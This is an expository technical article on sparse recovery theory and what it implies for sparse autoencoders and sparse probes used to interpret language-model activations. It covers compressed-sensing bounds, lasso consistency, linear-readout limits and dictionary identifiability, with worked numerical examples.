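# Sparse Recovery and Dense Neural Representations: What Sparse Autoencoders and Sparse Probes Can Find When Features Are Not Sparse

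## What do sparse-recovery guarantees assume, and what would it mean for features to be dense?

Sparse recovery is the problem of finding unknown numbers from fewer measurements than there are unknowns, assuming that nearly all the unknowns are zero. Without some such assumption, the problem has no unique answer. Geneticists and designers of medical scanners have faced this problem for decades. More recently, it has come up in neural network research, where sparse autoencoders and sparse probes are often used to study what a language model represents internally. Both tools are based on the assumption that only a few of the many things a network can represent matter at a time. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a large number of unknowns is rarely the main obstacle, because structure such as sparsity can make an otherwise ill-posed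 problem solvable.

### Activations, features and superposition

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a vector x of d numbers, the *activation*, and d usually runs to hundreds or thousands. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in this d-dimensional space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

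x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Here vⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is its strength on the current token. The list of strengths z is the *code*, and the matrix D whose columns are the directions is the *dictionary*, so x ≈ Dz. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where the sum might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", while thousands of other features have strength zero. The number of nonzero strengths is k, and the sparsity assumption is that k is small. This assumption about z does not make the activation x itself sparse, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A sum of four directions will normally be nonzero in every coordinate.

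Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the additive part of this account on an image network. They added the network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Adding the pixels of the two pictures did not produce a similar match. The evidence is weaker for the claim that every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all concepts are best represented this way) from a weak one (some are). They find support only for the weak version, and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. For instance, days of the week seem to lie around a circle in a plane in some language models. Sparse-recovery theory needs something close to the strong version, or at least needs whatever the sum leaves out to be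 small enough to treat as noise.

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, a model stores more than d features (m > d) along overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models because neurons can respond this way for other reasons.

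*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest useful example, which has three features in two dimensions. Three unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so the inner product of any two is −½, and feature strengths are zero or positive. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, then x = tv₁, and the inner products of x with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU function sets the negative values to zero, which gives exactly the right strengths, (t, 0, 0). Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

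Now let features 1 and 2 be active together, with strengths 1 and 0.4. The inner products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the same readout underestimates feature 1 and misses feature 2. Because v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, every other code for this activation adds the same constant to all three strengths, as in (1.5, 0.9, 0.5), so a procedure that finds the non-negative code with the smallest total still recovers (1, 0.4, 0). This procedure fails when all three features are active. For example, the code (1, 1, 1) gives x = 0, the same activation as no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two. Recovery therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how much computation the decoder does.

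### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that estimates them from a large collection of activations. It has two parts:

encoder: z = σ(Ex + b)  decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and an SAE normally has several times more latents than x has coordinates. Training adjusts the parameters to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few latents active. After training, the columns of D are the candidate feature directions. (In compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of sparse recovery, the map from x to z is called the "decoder" because it undoes the network's compression.) The average number of active latents per token is the SAE's *L0*, and SAE variants differ mainly in how they keep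 it low.

The *L1 SAE* takes σ to be ReLU and adds λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) to the loss. Its designers also fix the columns of D at unit length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. For a single latent whose correct strength is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2, so the penalty makes every active latent too weak by a fixed amount. This is called *shrinkage bias*. A *gated SAE* reduces it by using one computation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength.

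A *TopK SAE* has no such penalty. It keeps the K largest entries of Ex + b on each token and zeroes the rest. Barez and colleagues report common choices of K between 32 and 150. Some tokens presumably need more features than others, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the requirement that every token use the same K. A *BatchTopK SAE* allows BK active latents across a batch of B tokens, so K fixes only the average per token. After training, a single global threshold replaces this selection within the batch. A *JumpReLU SAE* gives each latent its own learned threshold θ, passes values above θ unchanged and zeroes those below, with a penalty on the number of active latents. That number does not vary smoothly, so training uses an approximate gradient. TopK and BatchTopK therefore set L0 directly, while L1 and JumpReLU control it through a coefficient in the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso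 stress that in either case, whoever trains the SAE has to choose a level of sparsity.

*AbsTopK* (2025) connects these designs to older sparse-coding methods. A standard way to find a sparse code z for a given dictionary is to repeatedly adjust z to reduce the reconstruction error, then apply a function that sets small entries to zero. The sparsity penalty determines this function. For an L1 penalty it is a ReLU with a shifted threshold, and for penalties that count nonzero entries it is JumpReLU or TopK. An SAE encoder amounts to one round of this procedure with learned weights in place of the exact ones, so it makes the same sparsity assumption as the classical solvers but does not iterate.

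### Sparse probes, the lasso and ridge

A *probe* has a narrower purpose. It is a linear classifier trained on labelled inputs to predict a label, such as "this text is in French", from the activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied *sparse probes*, which may give nonzero weight to at most q coordinates. Finding the best q coordinates is a hard combinatorial problem, so the paper used exact optimisation only for small q. Even for q = 3, a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about eleven billion possible triples. The usual shortcuts rank neurons by a score, such as the difference between a neuron's mean activation on positive and negative examples, and train the classifier on only the top q. Other researchers train sparse probes on SAE latents instead of neurons.

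Statisticians met the choice of a few predictors out of many long before, in linear regression. There are n samples and p predictors, arranged in an n × p matrix X, and the labels follow y = Xβ + noise. When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data equally well, and least squares cannot choose among them. The two standard remedies add a penalty:

ridge: minimise (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ βⱼ²
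lasso: minimise (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Ridge has the closed-form solution (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ, so all of them shrink but none becomes zero. The lasso instead moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero, which is the same arithmetic as in the L1 SAE.

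The lasso's guarantees depend on s, the number of coefficients that are truly nonzero. In the form that Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, review, the estimate β̂ satisfies

(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β)‖² + λ Σ |β̂ⱼ − βⱼ| ≤ 4λ²s/φ²

provided that λ is large enough to dominate the noise, which means of order √(log p / n). The constant φ measures how well the data separate the relevant predictors from the irrelevant ones, and the bound requires it to be above zero. Putting in the size of λ makes the prediction error at most of order s log p / n. With s = 10 and p = 10,000, a few thousand samples bring that down to a few hundredths. With s = p and fewer samples than predictors the bound is so large that it promises nothing.

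"The lasso works" can mean three things, and theorems about one do not transfer to the others. *Prediction consistency* means that the predictions from the estimate β̂ approach those from the true β as the amount of data grows. *Estimation consistency* means that, in the same limit, the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones, ‖β̂ − β‖ → 0. *Support consistency* means that the probability of identifying exactly which coefficients are nonzero tends to one.

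Suppose two latents always fire together at equal strength, and the label depends on the first. The coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all predict perfectly and have the same lasso penalty, so the lasso can predict the label but cannot determine which coefficients are correct. An estimator that leaves a weight of 1/n on an irrelevant predictor, where n is the number of samples, can converge to the right coefficients without ever selecting the right set of predictors. An estimator can also select the right set but permanently shrink the coefficients.

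The conditions grow stricter from prediction to estimation to support recovery. Chatterjee (2013), in *Assumptionless consistency of the Lasso*, proved prediction consistency for bounded predictors, however correlated, given enough samples relative to log p and a known, fixed bound on Σ|βⱼ|. The result does not involve the number of nonzero coefficients. *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015) adds that strong correlations can leave the lasso's guaranteed rate far worse than the best achievable one, even though they do not make prediction intrinsically harder. For estimation, the standard results require that no sparse combination of predictors comes close to cancelling out. Support consistency also requires that the irrelevant predictors not correlate too closely with the relevant ones (the "irrepresentable condition") and that the true coefficients not be too small to detect,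 as *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) explains. *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso for potentially misspecified models* (2010) concludes that exact selection by the lasso works only in a rather narrow range of problems. This is a difficulty for interpretability, where the aim is often to identify the latents that carry a concept, because good predictions alone do not show that the lasso has selected the right ones.

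### Three tasks

Studies of activations use sparse recovery for three separate tasks: inferring the code of a single activation when the dictionary is known, learning the dictionary, and regressing a label on neurons or latents. All three can use an L1 penalty, which makes them easy to confuse, but "sample size" and "sparsity" refer to different quantities in each.

| Task | What is given | Samples | Predictors | What has to be sparse |
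|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a code | One activation x and the dictionary D | The d coordinates of x | The m feature directions | The code: k of m strengths nonzero |
| Learning the dictionary | Activations from many tokens | The tokens | None; the m directions are themselves unknown | The code of each token |
| Regressing a label | n labelled inputs | The n inputs | p neurons or latents | The coefficients: s of p nonzero |

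The first row misleads most often. Inferring a code is formally a regression, x = Dz + noise, with one equation for each coordinate of the activation. The sample size is therefore d, which the model's architecture fixes. Running the model on another billion tokens produces a billion more regressions of the same size but adds no equations to the first, so the extra data doesn't reduce the error the way a larger sample usually would. Compressed sensing instead gives a limit on k for given d and m.

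More text helps in learning the dictionary, because every token carries some information about the same m directions. But even with unlimited text, a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not be the true one, because different dictionaries can explain the same data. The classical analysis applies to regression on a label, where n grows with the number of labeled examples.

Besides sparsity, all three tasks require that the predictors not overlap too much. In the plane with three features, the problem came both from having three active features and from their directions summing to zero.

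### Four senses of "dense"

Because sparsity means something different in each task, "dense" has at least four meanings in this literature. A *dense code* has many features active on the same input, so k is large. A *dense feature* is active on a large share of inputs. A regression has a *dense coefficient vector* when most predictors have nonzero true coefficients of similar size. An activation may also contain a *dense low-dimensional component* on top of a sparse code. This component varies on every input but stays within a few dimensions.

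A layer can have a dense feature and still have a sparse code. In a layer with d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, one feature, such as a marker of position in the text, might be active on 90% of tokens and each of the other 9,999 on 0.1%. An average token would then have about eleven active features. If every feature were instead active on 5% of tokens, no single feature would be dense, but the average token would have 500 active features to recover from only 1,000 coordinates.

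The regression coefficients can be sparse or dense in both layers. Suppose the label in the first layer is reading difficulty, and each of the 10,000 features nudges it slightly up or down. The regression then has 10,000 nonzero coefficients, even though any one token involves only eleven features. If the label in the second layer is "in French" and depends on one feature, the regression has a single nonzero coefficient (s = 1), although the code is dense.

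The number of predictors a probe needs also depends on which predictors it uses. If the French direction has some weight on all 1,000 neurons, a probe on neurons may need all of them, while a probe on perfect latents would need one. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues study only neurons inside the network's feed-forward blocks. A nonlinear function acts on each of these neurons separately, which is some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. They see no reason to expect such alignment, and therefore no reason to expect sparse probes to work, in the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

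The low-dimensional case has the form x = Dz + Bu + noise, where B has only r columns, perhaps five, and u takes new nonzero values on every token. In the first imaginary layer, this raises the number of unknown strengths from eleven to sixteen, which is harmless. But B becomes harder to interpret, because rotating its columns and rotating u to match leaves the product Bu unchanged. If u has no preferred axes of its own, sparsity gives no reason to choose one set of axes over another.

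Something like this may occur in practice. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) found that latents that fire on a large share of tokens tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. We would expect this if activations vary in both directions along an axis, because a non-negative latent can represent only one of them. When Sun and Stolfo removed the subspace that these latents span and trained new SAEs on what remained, few new dense latents formed, which suggests that the density is a property of the activations rather than an accident of training. A dense component of this kind can be estimated and subtracted before searching for sparse features, but there is no comparable component to subtract when five hundred features are active at once and spread over the whole space.

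## If the feature directions are known, how many active features can be recovered from one activation?

Suppose an analyst already has the correct dictionary D, with every feature direction scaled to unit length. The analyst must still find the code z behind a single activation x = Dz, which means finding m strengths from d numbers. Compressed sensing studies this problem. Its standard theorems allow strengths of either sign, but SAE latents are never negative, so the theorems' limits on the number of active features can be too strict for SAEs.

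### When only one sparse code fits

The *spark* of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If the spark is greater than 2k, two different k-sparse codes (codes with at most k active features) cannot produce the same activation. Suppose that Dz = Dz′ for two k-sparse codes z and z′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z and z′ were different, at most 2k columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being greater than 2k. The converse also holds. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, moving half the terms of the dependency to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for one activation.

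Any two of the previous section's three directions at 120° are independent, and all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. Unique recovery fails with two active features because v₁ = −v₂ − v₃. The earlier example avoided this ambiguity by requiring non-negative strengths.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, no method can recover all signed codes if they may have more than 1,152 active features, however much computation it uses.

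Spark does not account for noise. Two directions one degree apart are independent, but a little noise would make it impossible to tell which of them was active. Spark is also hard to compute. *Mutual coherence*, μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. It is much easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark. If q columns are dependent and v₁ is the one with the largest absolute weight, c₁, in the dependency, then taking the inner product of the dependency with v₁ gives |c₁| ≤ (q − 1)μ|c₁|, so q is at least 1 + 1/μ. A k-sparse code is therefore unique whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

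This guarantee covers only a small number of active features. By the Welch bound, m unit vectors in d dimensions have coherence of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). With d = 2,304 and m = 32,768, that is about 0.020, so even a dictionary with the lowest possible coherence gets a guarantee only up to k = 25. In general, the limit is about √d/2. It is this low because the guarantee assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add up.

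The *restricted isometry property* looks at whole sets of columns instead. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. When δₛ is close to zero, any s columns behave almost like perpendicular vectors. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code maps to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k. The property also handles noise, since two k-sparse codes a distance r apart give activations at least r√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart.

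### Recovery by basis pursuit

Uniqueness is no help in finding the code. There are about 4 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 10 active features out of 32,768, and finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Basis pursuit* replaces the count of active features with the sum of their strengths:

minimise |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ| subject to Dz = x

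This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The lasso penalises the same sum but does not insist on an exact fit.

Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if and only if D has the *nullspace property*, meaning that for every nonzero h with Dh = 0, the k largest entries of h make up less than half of its total absolute value (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012, *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*). In the three-feature example, h is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Its largest entry is a third of the total, so basis pursuit always recovers a single active feature. Its two largest entries make up two thirds, so basis pursuit fails on some pairs. For example, given the activation for (1, 0.4, 0), basis pursuit with signed strengths returns (0.6, 0, −0.4), which has a smaller total absolute value.

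One version of the restricted isometry condition guarantees the same result when δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. The three directions have δ₂ = 0.5, so they fail this test at k = 1, even though basis pursuit succeeds there. A dictionary that fails the test may therefore still allow recovery.

Restricted isometry is useful mainly because random dictionaries have it at much larger k than coherence bounds can guarantee. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) reviews results for matrices with independent Gaussian entries, which satisfy the paper's restricted isometry condition with overwhelming probability as long as k is at most a constant times d/log(m/d). Equivalently, d has to be of order k log(m/k). This is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k of the m features are active, so it would be surprising if a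 much smaller d were enough.

If the unknown constant is one and the logarithm is natural, a dictionary of m = 32,768 features needs about 1,020 dimensions at k = 200 and about 2,830 at k = 750. A layer with d = 2,304 would reach its limit near k = 570. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and a constant of two would lower that limit to about 230. Klindt and colleagues drew the same boundary for the widths of several real models, also without the constants.

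### Codes that are only nearly sparse

A real activation may contain a few strong features and many weak ones. It may also contain something that the sum of directions leaves out, which the theory treats as noise of length at most ε. The noisy version of basis pursuit accepts any code that reproduces x to within ε and picks the one with the smallest total strength. If the restricted isometry constants are small enough, Candes and colleagues prove that its answer ẑ satisfies

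‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂ · (sum of |zⱼ| outside the k largest)/√k

For δ₄ₖ = 1/5, the constants are about 12 and 8.8.

Suppose first that z is exactly k-sparse, and let h = ẑ − z be the error. Since ẑ has the smallest sum of absolute values among codes that reproduce x to within ε, the absolute values of h on inactive features cannot add up to more than those on active ones. Most of h therefore lies on a few coordinates, where restricted isometry makes Dh nearly as long as h. But z and ẑ both reproduce x to within ε, so Dh has length at most 2ε, and h must be short as well. If z also has weak features, the error outside the k strongest features can be larger by up to twice the sum of the weak features' absolute values, which is why that sum appears in the bound.

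Suppose a code has 100 features of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.05. With k = 100, the weak features sum to 50, and dividing by √100 gives a tail term of 5, although the tail's length, √(1,000 × 0.05²), is only about 1.6. With the constant of 8.8, the bound allows an error of about 44. Guessing zero for every strength would give an error of 10.1, the length of the whole code.

A group of q equally weak features gives a tail term of √(q/k) times their combined length. Many weak features therefore loosen the bound more than a few stronger ones with the same combined length. The bound is much more useful when strengths fall off quickly. Candes and colleagues show that if the j-th largest strength is at most proportional to j⁻ʳ with r > 1, the tail term shrinks with k at the same rate as the error from keeping only the k largest entries.

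Counting all 1,100 features as active would remove the tail, but recovery would then require about 3,700 dimensions with m = 32,768. The weak features could instead be treated as noise. If the feature directions are random, this noise has a length of about 1.6, and the error bound from the theorem for exactly sparse codes is about 14, which is still larger than the length of the code itself.

Recovery can still succeed when the bound is uninformative. If we knew which 100 features were strong, ordinary least squares in 2,304 random dimensions would estimate their strengths with a total error of only about 0.3. It would miss the weak features entirely, which matters if we are interested in one of them.

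### Reading features with a single linear map

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A linear probe needs much less computation because it estimates the strength of feature i as the inner product ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ of the activation x with a fixed vector bᵢ. A neuron in the network's next layer starts with the same kind of weighted sum, so what a linear probe can recover also helps show which features the network itself can easily use.

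Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the linear representation hypothesis in two. *Linear representation* means that x = Dz. *Linear accessibility* means that fixed probes can also read the strengths back from x. They ask how large d must be for suitable directions and probes to exist, such that every readout is within ε of the truth for every code with at most k nonzero strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that

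d = O(k² log m / ε²) is enough, and
d = Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) is necessary,

where the constant in the lower bound depends on ε. The number of features m can still grow exponentially with d. The number active at once is much more restricted, since d now has to grow nearly as k² and not as k.

The reason is interference. If feature i is inactive, its probe should output zero but instead outputs the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, vⱼ⟩ over the active features j. For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues choose directions with random entries ±1/√d and use each direction as its own probe. When d is of order k² log m / ε², the overlaps between different directions are probably all below ε/k, so k of them add up to at most ε.

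The lower bound has to rule out every other arrangement, including ones where the probes differ from the feature directions. The m × m matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, vⱼ⟩ between probes bᵢ and feature directions vⱼ has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a matrix must have high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem in graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have interference above ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these change the probe's reading in the same direction, so activating them together shifts the reading by more than ε even when the probe's own feature is absent.

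Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't change the order of magnitude of the lower bound. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and require only that the output be positive exactly when the feature is on. An increasing function preserves order, so if its output separates "on" from "off", a threshold on the plain linear readout would too, and the lower bound applies to that threshold. This argument covers ReLU-type encoders, where each latent has a fixed threshold, but it doesn't directly cover TopK encoders, where the cut-off depends on the other latents.

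The table gives the width each formula requires for m = 32,768, with all constants set to one.

| Active features k | Sparse optimisation, k log(m/k) | Linear readout, (k²/log k) log(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 350 |
| 35 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 1,020 | 38,000 |
| 750 | 2,830 | over 300,000 |

On these figures, a layer with 2,304 dimensions could support about 35 active features with linear readout, compared with about 570 for sparse optimisation. The linear column needs more caution, because only its first row is within the range of the theorem and the others extrapolate its formula. The lower bound requires ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m, which is 0.39 at k = 10 but about 35 at k = 200, a meaningless value for strengths no larger than 1. The figure of 38,000 also exceeds m = 32,768, the number of dimensions that would give every feature its own.

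In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did the same calculation for a million features with 100 active. They got 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and they point out that a typical width of 4,096 falls between the two.

These requirements are all for the worst combination of k features. For a typical combination of random directions, some of the interference cancels, and the error in a readout is about √(k/d) when the active strengths are 1. At k = 200 and d = 2,304, this error is 0.29. A detector with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag about 1,500 absent features along with the 200 active ones, but at k = 35 it would flag only about one absent feature. By this estimate, avoiding false detections requires a width of about 8k log m, which grows in proportion to k, whereas the width needed to handle every combination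 grows quadratically. A trained network's directions are not random, and features that occur together may overlap more than this estimate assumes, so the width actually needed could be larger or smaller.

### The gap between an SAE encoder and the best sparse code

An SAE encoder is also a single linear map followed by a simple function. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that such an encoder cannot exactly recover every sparse code when m > d and two or more features can be active, even where compressed sensing guarantees recovery is possible. They call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*. The encoder is "amortised" because it is trained once and then applied to every activation, so inference doesn't require solving a new problem each time.

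The proof is easiest to follow for a ReLU encoder without a bias and for non-negative strengths. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes Wz, where W = ED is an m × m matrix. If only feature j is active, with strength 1, then entry j of the result must be 1 and every other entry must be zero or negative. If features i and j are both active with strength 1, entry i becomes 1 + Wᵢⱼ. It must still equal 1, so Wᵢⱼ must be zero. Repeating this for every pair makes W the identity matrix, which has rank m. But D maps into only d dimensions, so W has rank at most d, which is a contradiction when m > d. This failure occurred in the three-feature example, where the encoder returned 0.8 and zero for strengths of 1 and 0.4.

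This worst-case result about exact recovery does not imply that the errors are large or common. O'Neill and colleagues note earlier proofs that similar encoders recover most codes drawn from suitable random distributions if training starts close to the true dictionary. The rank argument also does not apply to methods that refine their estimate over several steps.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They gave each method the true dictionary and scored it by the correlation between inferred and true strengths. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. Taking the SAE's answer and optimising it separately for each input scored higher still. In another test, they trained encoders directly on the true strengths. The extra layer's advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features,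 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions than in the small version.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared methods on the language model GPT-2 Small, where d = 768, using 16,896 latents. For each method, they picked 500 latents at random and had one copy of GPT-4o write a description of each. A second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse-coding method. If better inference were all that mattered, the iterative method should have beaten the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues think they probably trained it poorly. Each method also learned its own dictionary, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

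### Which conditions researchers have checked on trained networks

Applying these theorems to a real network requires knowing the properties of its dictionary that they depend on. Coherence is easy to compute. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the spark, or the best restricted isometry or nullspace constant, is NP-hard, and *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) reached a similar conclusion for checking a proposed restricted isometry constant. A direct check at k = 10 would have to examine about 10⁷² sets of 20 columns. Random matrices don't need to be checked individually, because a proof covers nearly all of them, but training does not produce random directions.

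Researchers have therefore tested whether dictionaries learned by SAEs satisfy weaker conditions. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that they satisfy k < c/μ, where k is the number of directions active at once and μ is the largest overlap between learned directions. The constant c is unspecified, so this is weak support for recovery. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the mean squared overlap, which can be small even if a few pairs of directions are nearly parallel.

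*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that SAE dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near-opposite, like the pairs of dense latents in the previous section. Such a pair brings the dictionary's coherence close to 1. If the two directions are exact opposites, the spark is 2, and the signed theory can't guarantee recovery of even one active feature. Allowing latents to be negative removes the need for the second direction.

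Nelson and colleagues propose an *approximate restricted isometry property* that can be measured in practice. It requires near-isometry only on the combined set of latents active in two codes that the SAE actually produces. They report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy this condition, and they prove that, together with other assumptions about the data, it makes the codes nearly unique. But the check covers only combinations that the SAE produces, so if the SAE systematically activates the wrong latents, the check may never cover the combinations that matter.

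*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constrains the SAE's dictionary so that its spark provably exceeds 2k. This guarantees that any k-sparse code in that dictionary is unique, but not that the network uses the dictionary's directions.

None of these checks establishes spark or restricted isometry for the network's own feature directions, which remain unknown. Researchers also have to estimate how many features are active on a token and the total strength of the weak ones. All of this is known in synthetic data, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that iterative inference with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tried, including for combinations of features absent from the training data. The same algorithm recovered the codes less well when it used a dictionary learned by an SAE.

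## Can the feature directions themselves be learned, and do sparse autoencoders learn them?

When the dictionary D is unknown, researchers have to estimate it together with the code of every activation. Different dictionaries can explain the same data, as mentioned earlier, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the algebraic reason. For any invertible m × m matrix M,

x = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the directions DM with the codes M⁻¹z fit every activation exactly as well as the true directions and codes.

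### How sparse, varied codes identify a dictionary

Sparsity rules out most choices of M because they turn sparse codes into dense ones. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along m lines through the origin, and those lines are the feature directions. If two are active at a time, the activations lie in planes, each spanned by two feature directions. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Only the order of the features and the scale of each strength remain arbitrary, and neither matters for interpretation.

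The codes also have to vary in which features they combine. If features 1 and 2 always appear together, the data determine the plane they span but not which two directions in it are the features. And k has to be well below d. Once k reaches d, any d linearly independent directions can reconstruct every activation, so requiring k-sparse codes rules out almost nothing.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sparse data can determine the dictionary that generated them. If the true dictionary has spark greater than 2k, and the data include enough different codes for every combination of k features, then any dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes must match the true one, up to order and scale. The proof is short for k = 1. An activation containing only feature i must be a multiple of a single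 direction in the other dictionary. Two features cannot share that direction, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one. For larger k, the proof first matches the k-dimensional subspaces, then uses their intersections to isolate single directions.

As k grows, the amount of data becomes a problem. One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random codes from each possible combination of k features. With m = 32,768, that is 1.6 billion activations at k = 2, about 23 trillion at k = 3 and about 4 × 10³⁹ at k = 10. This much data is sufficient but not necessary, and far less is enough under stronger assumptions about the codes.

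Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assumed that each feature is active independently with probability θ, and that the number of features equals the number of dimensions, d. They looked at one feature across all activations instead of one activation across all features. If θ = 0.1, a single feature has nonzero strength on 10% of activations, but a mixture of two features is nonzero on 19%. The true features are therefore the sparsest patterns that a linear readout of the data can produce. At θ = 0.9 the figures are 90% and 99%, so the difference shrinks as the codes become denser. Spielman and colleagues proved that on the order of d log d activations are enough to make the dictionary unique, as long as θ is below some constant. For d = 2,304, this is about 18,000 activations if the unknown constant multiplying d log d is one.

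Finding the dictionary efficiently requires much sparser codes. The algorithm from Spielman and colleagues searches for sparse patterns by solving linear programs, each using one activation (or the sum of two) as a constraint. This works only if the constraint involves at most about 1/θ active features, where θ is the fraction of features that are typically active. A typical activation has θd active features, which is below 1/θ only when θd is below √d. With 2,304 dimensions, the algorithm can handle about 48 active features. Spielman and colleagues also proved that algorithms of this kind fail at order √(d log d), or about 134. Between a few dozen active features and a constant fraction of all features, the data determine the dictionary but this method cannot extract it.

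The argument also depends on having no superposition. When m is greater than d, a linear readout of the activations generally can't isolate an individual feature, so the true features are no longer among the patterns the algorithm searches.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that the usual objective, reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, has a local minimum close to the true dictionary with high probability, even with noise, outliers and more features than dimensions. Its sparsity condition limits the total overlap between any one direction and k others. If every overlap is 0.02, the Welch bound from the earlier example, fifty overlaps add up to 1, so the guarantee covers a few dozen active features at most. The guarantee is also local, so a training run that starts far from the true dictionary may end in a different minimum.

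### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Unlike these results, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes SAE training, and it proves that a procedure at least close to one in use recovers the feature directions. It assumes that each activation is a non-negative combination of a constant number of features, s, whose directions overlap little. It also assumes that features rarely occur together. For every pair of features i and j, the share of inputs containing i that also contain j must be far below 1/√m.

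With 32,768 features, 1/√m is about 0.55%. If features were independent and equally common, meeting this limit would require far fewer than 181 to be active at once, although the theorem keeps s fixed as m grows. Real concepts can exceed the limit even when few features are active. For example, a feature for "France" presumably never fires without one for "country", so "country" is active 100% of the time that "France" is. A dense feature active on 90% of inputs also violates the condition, even if every other feature is rare.

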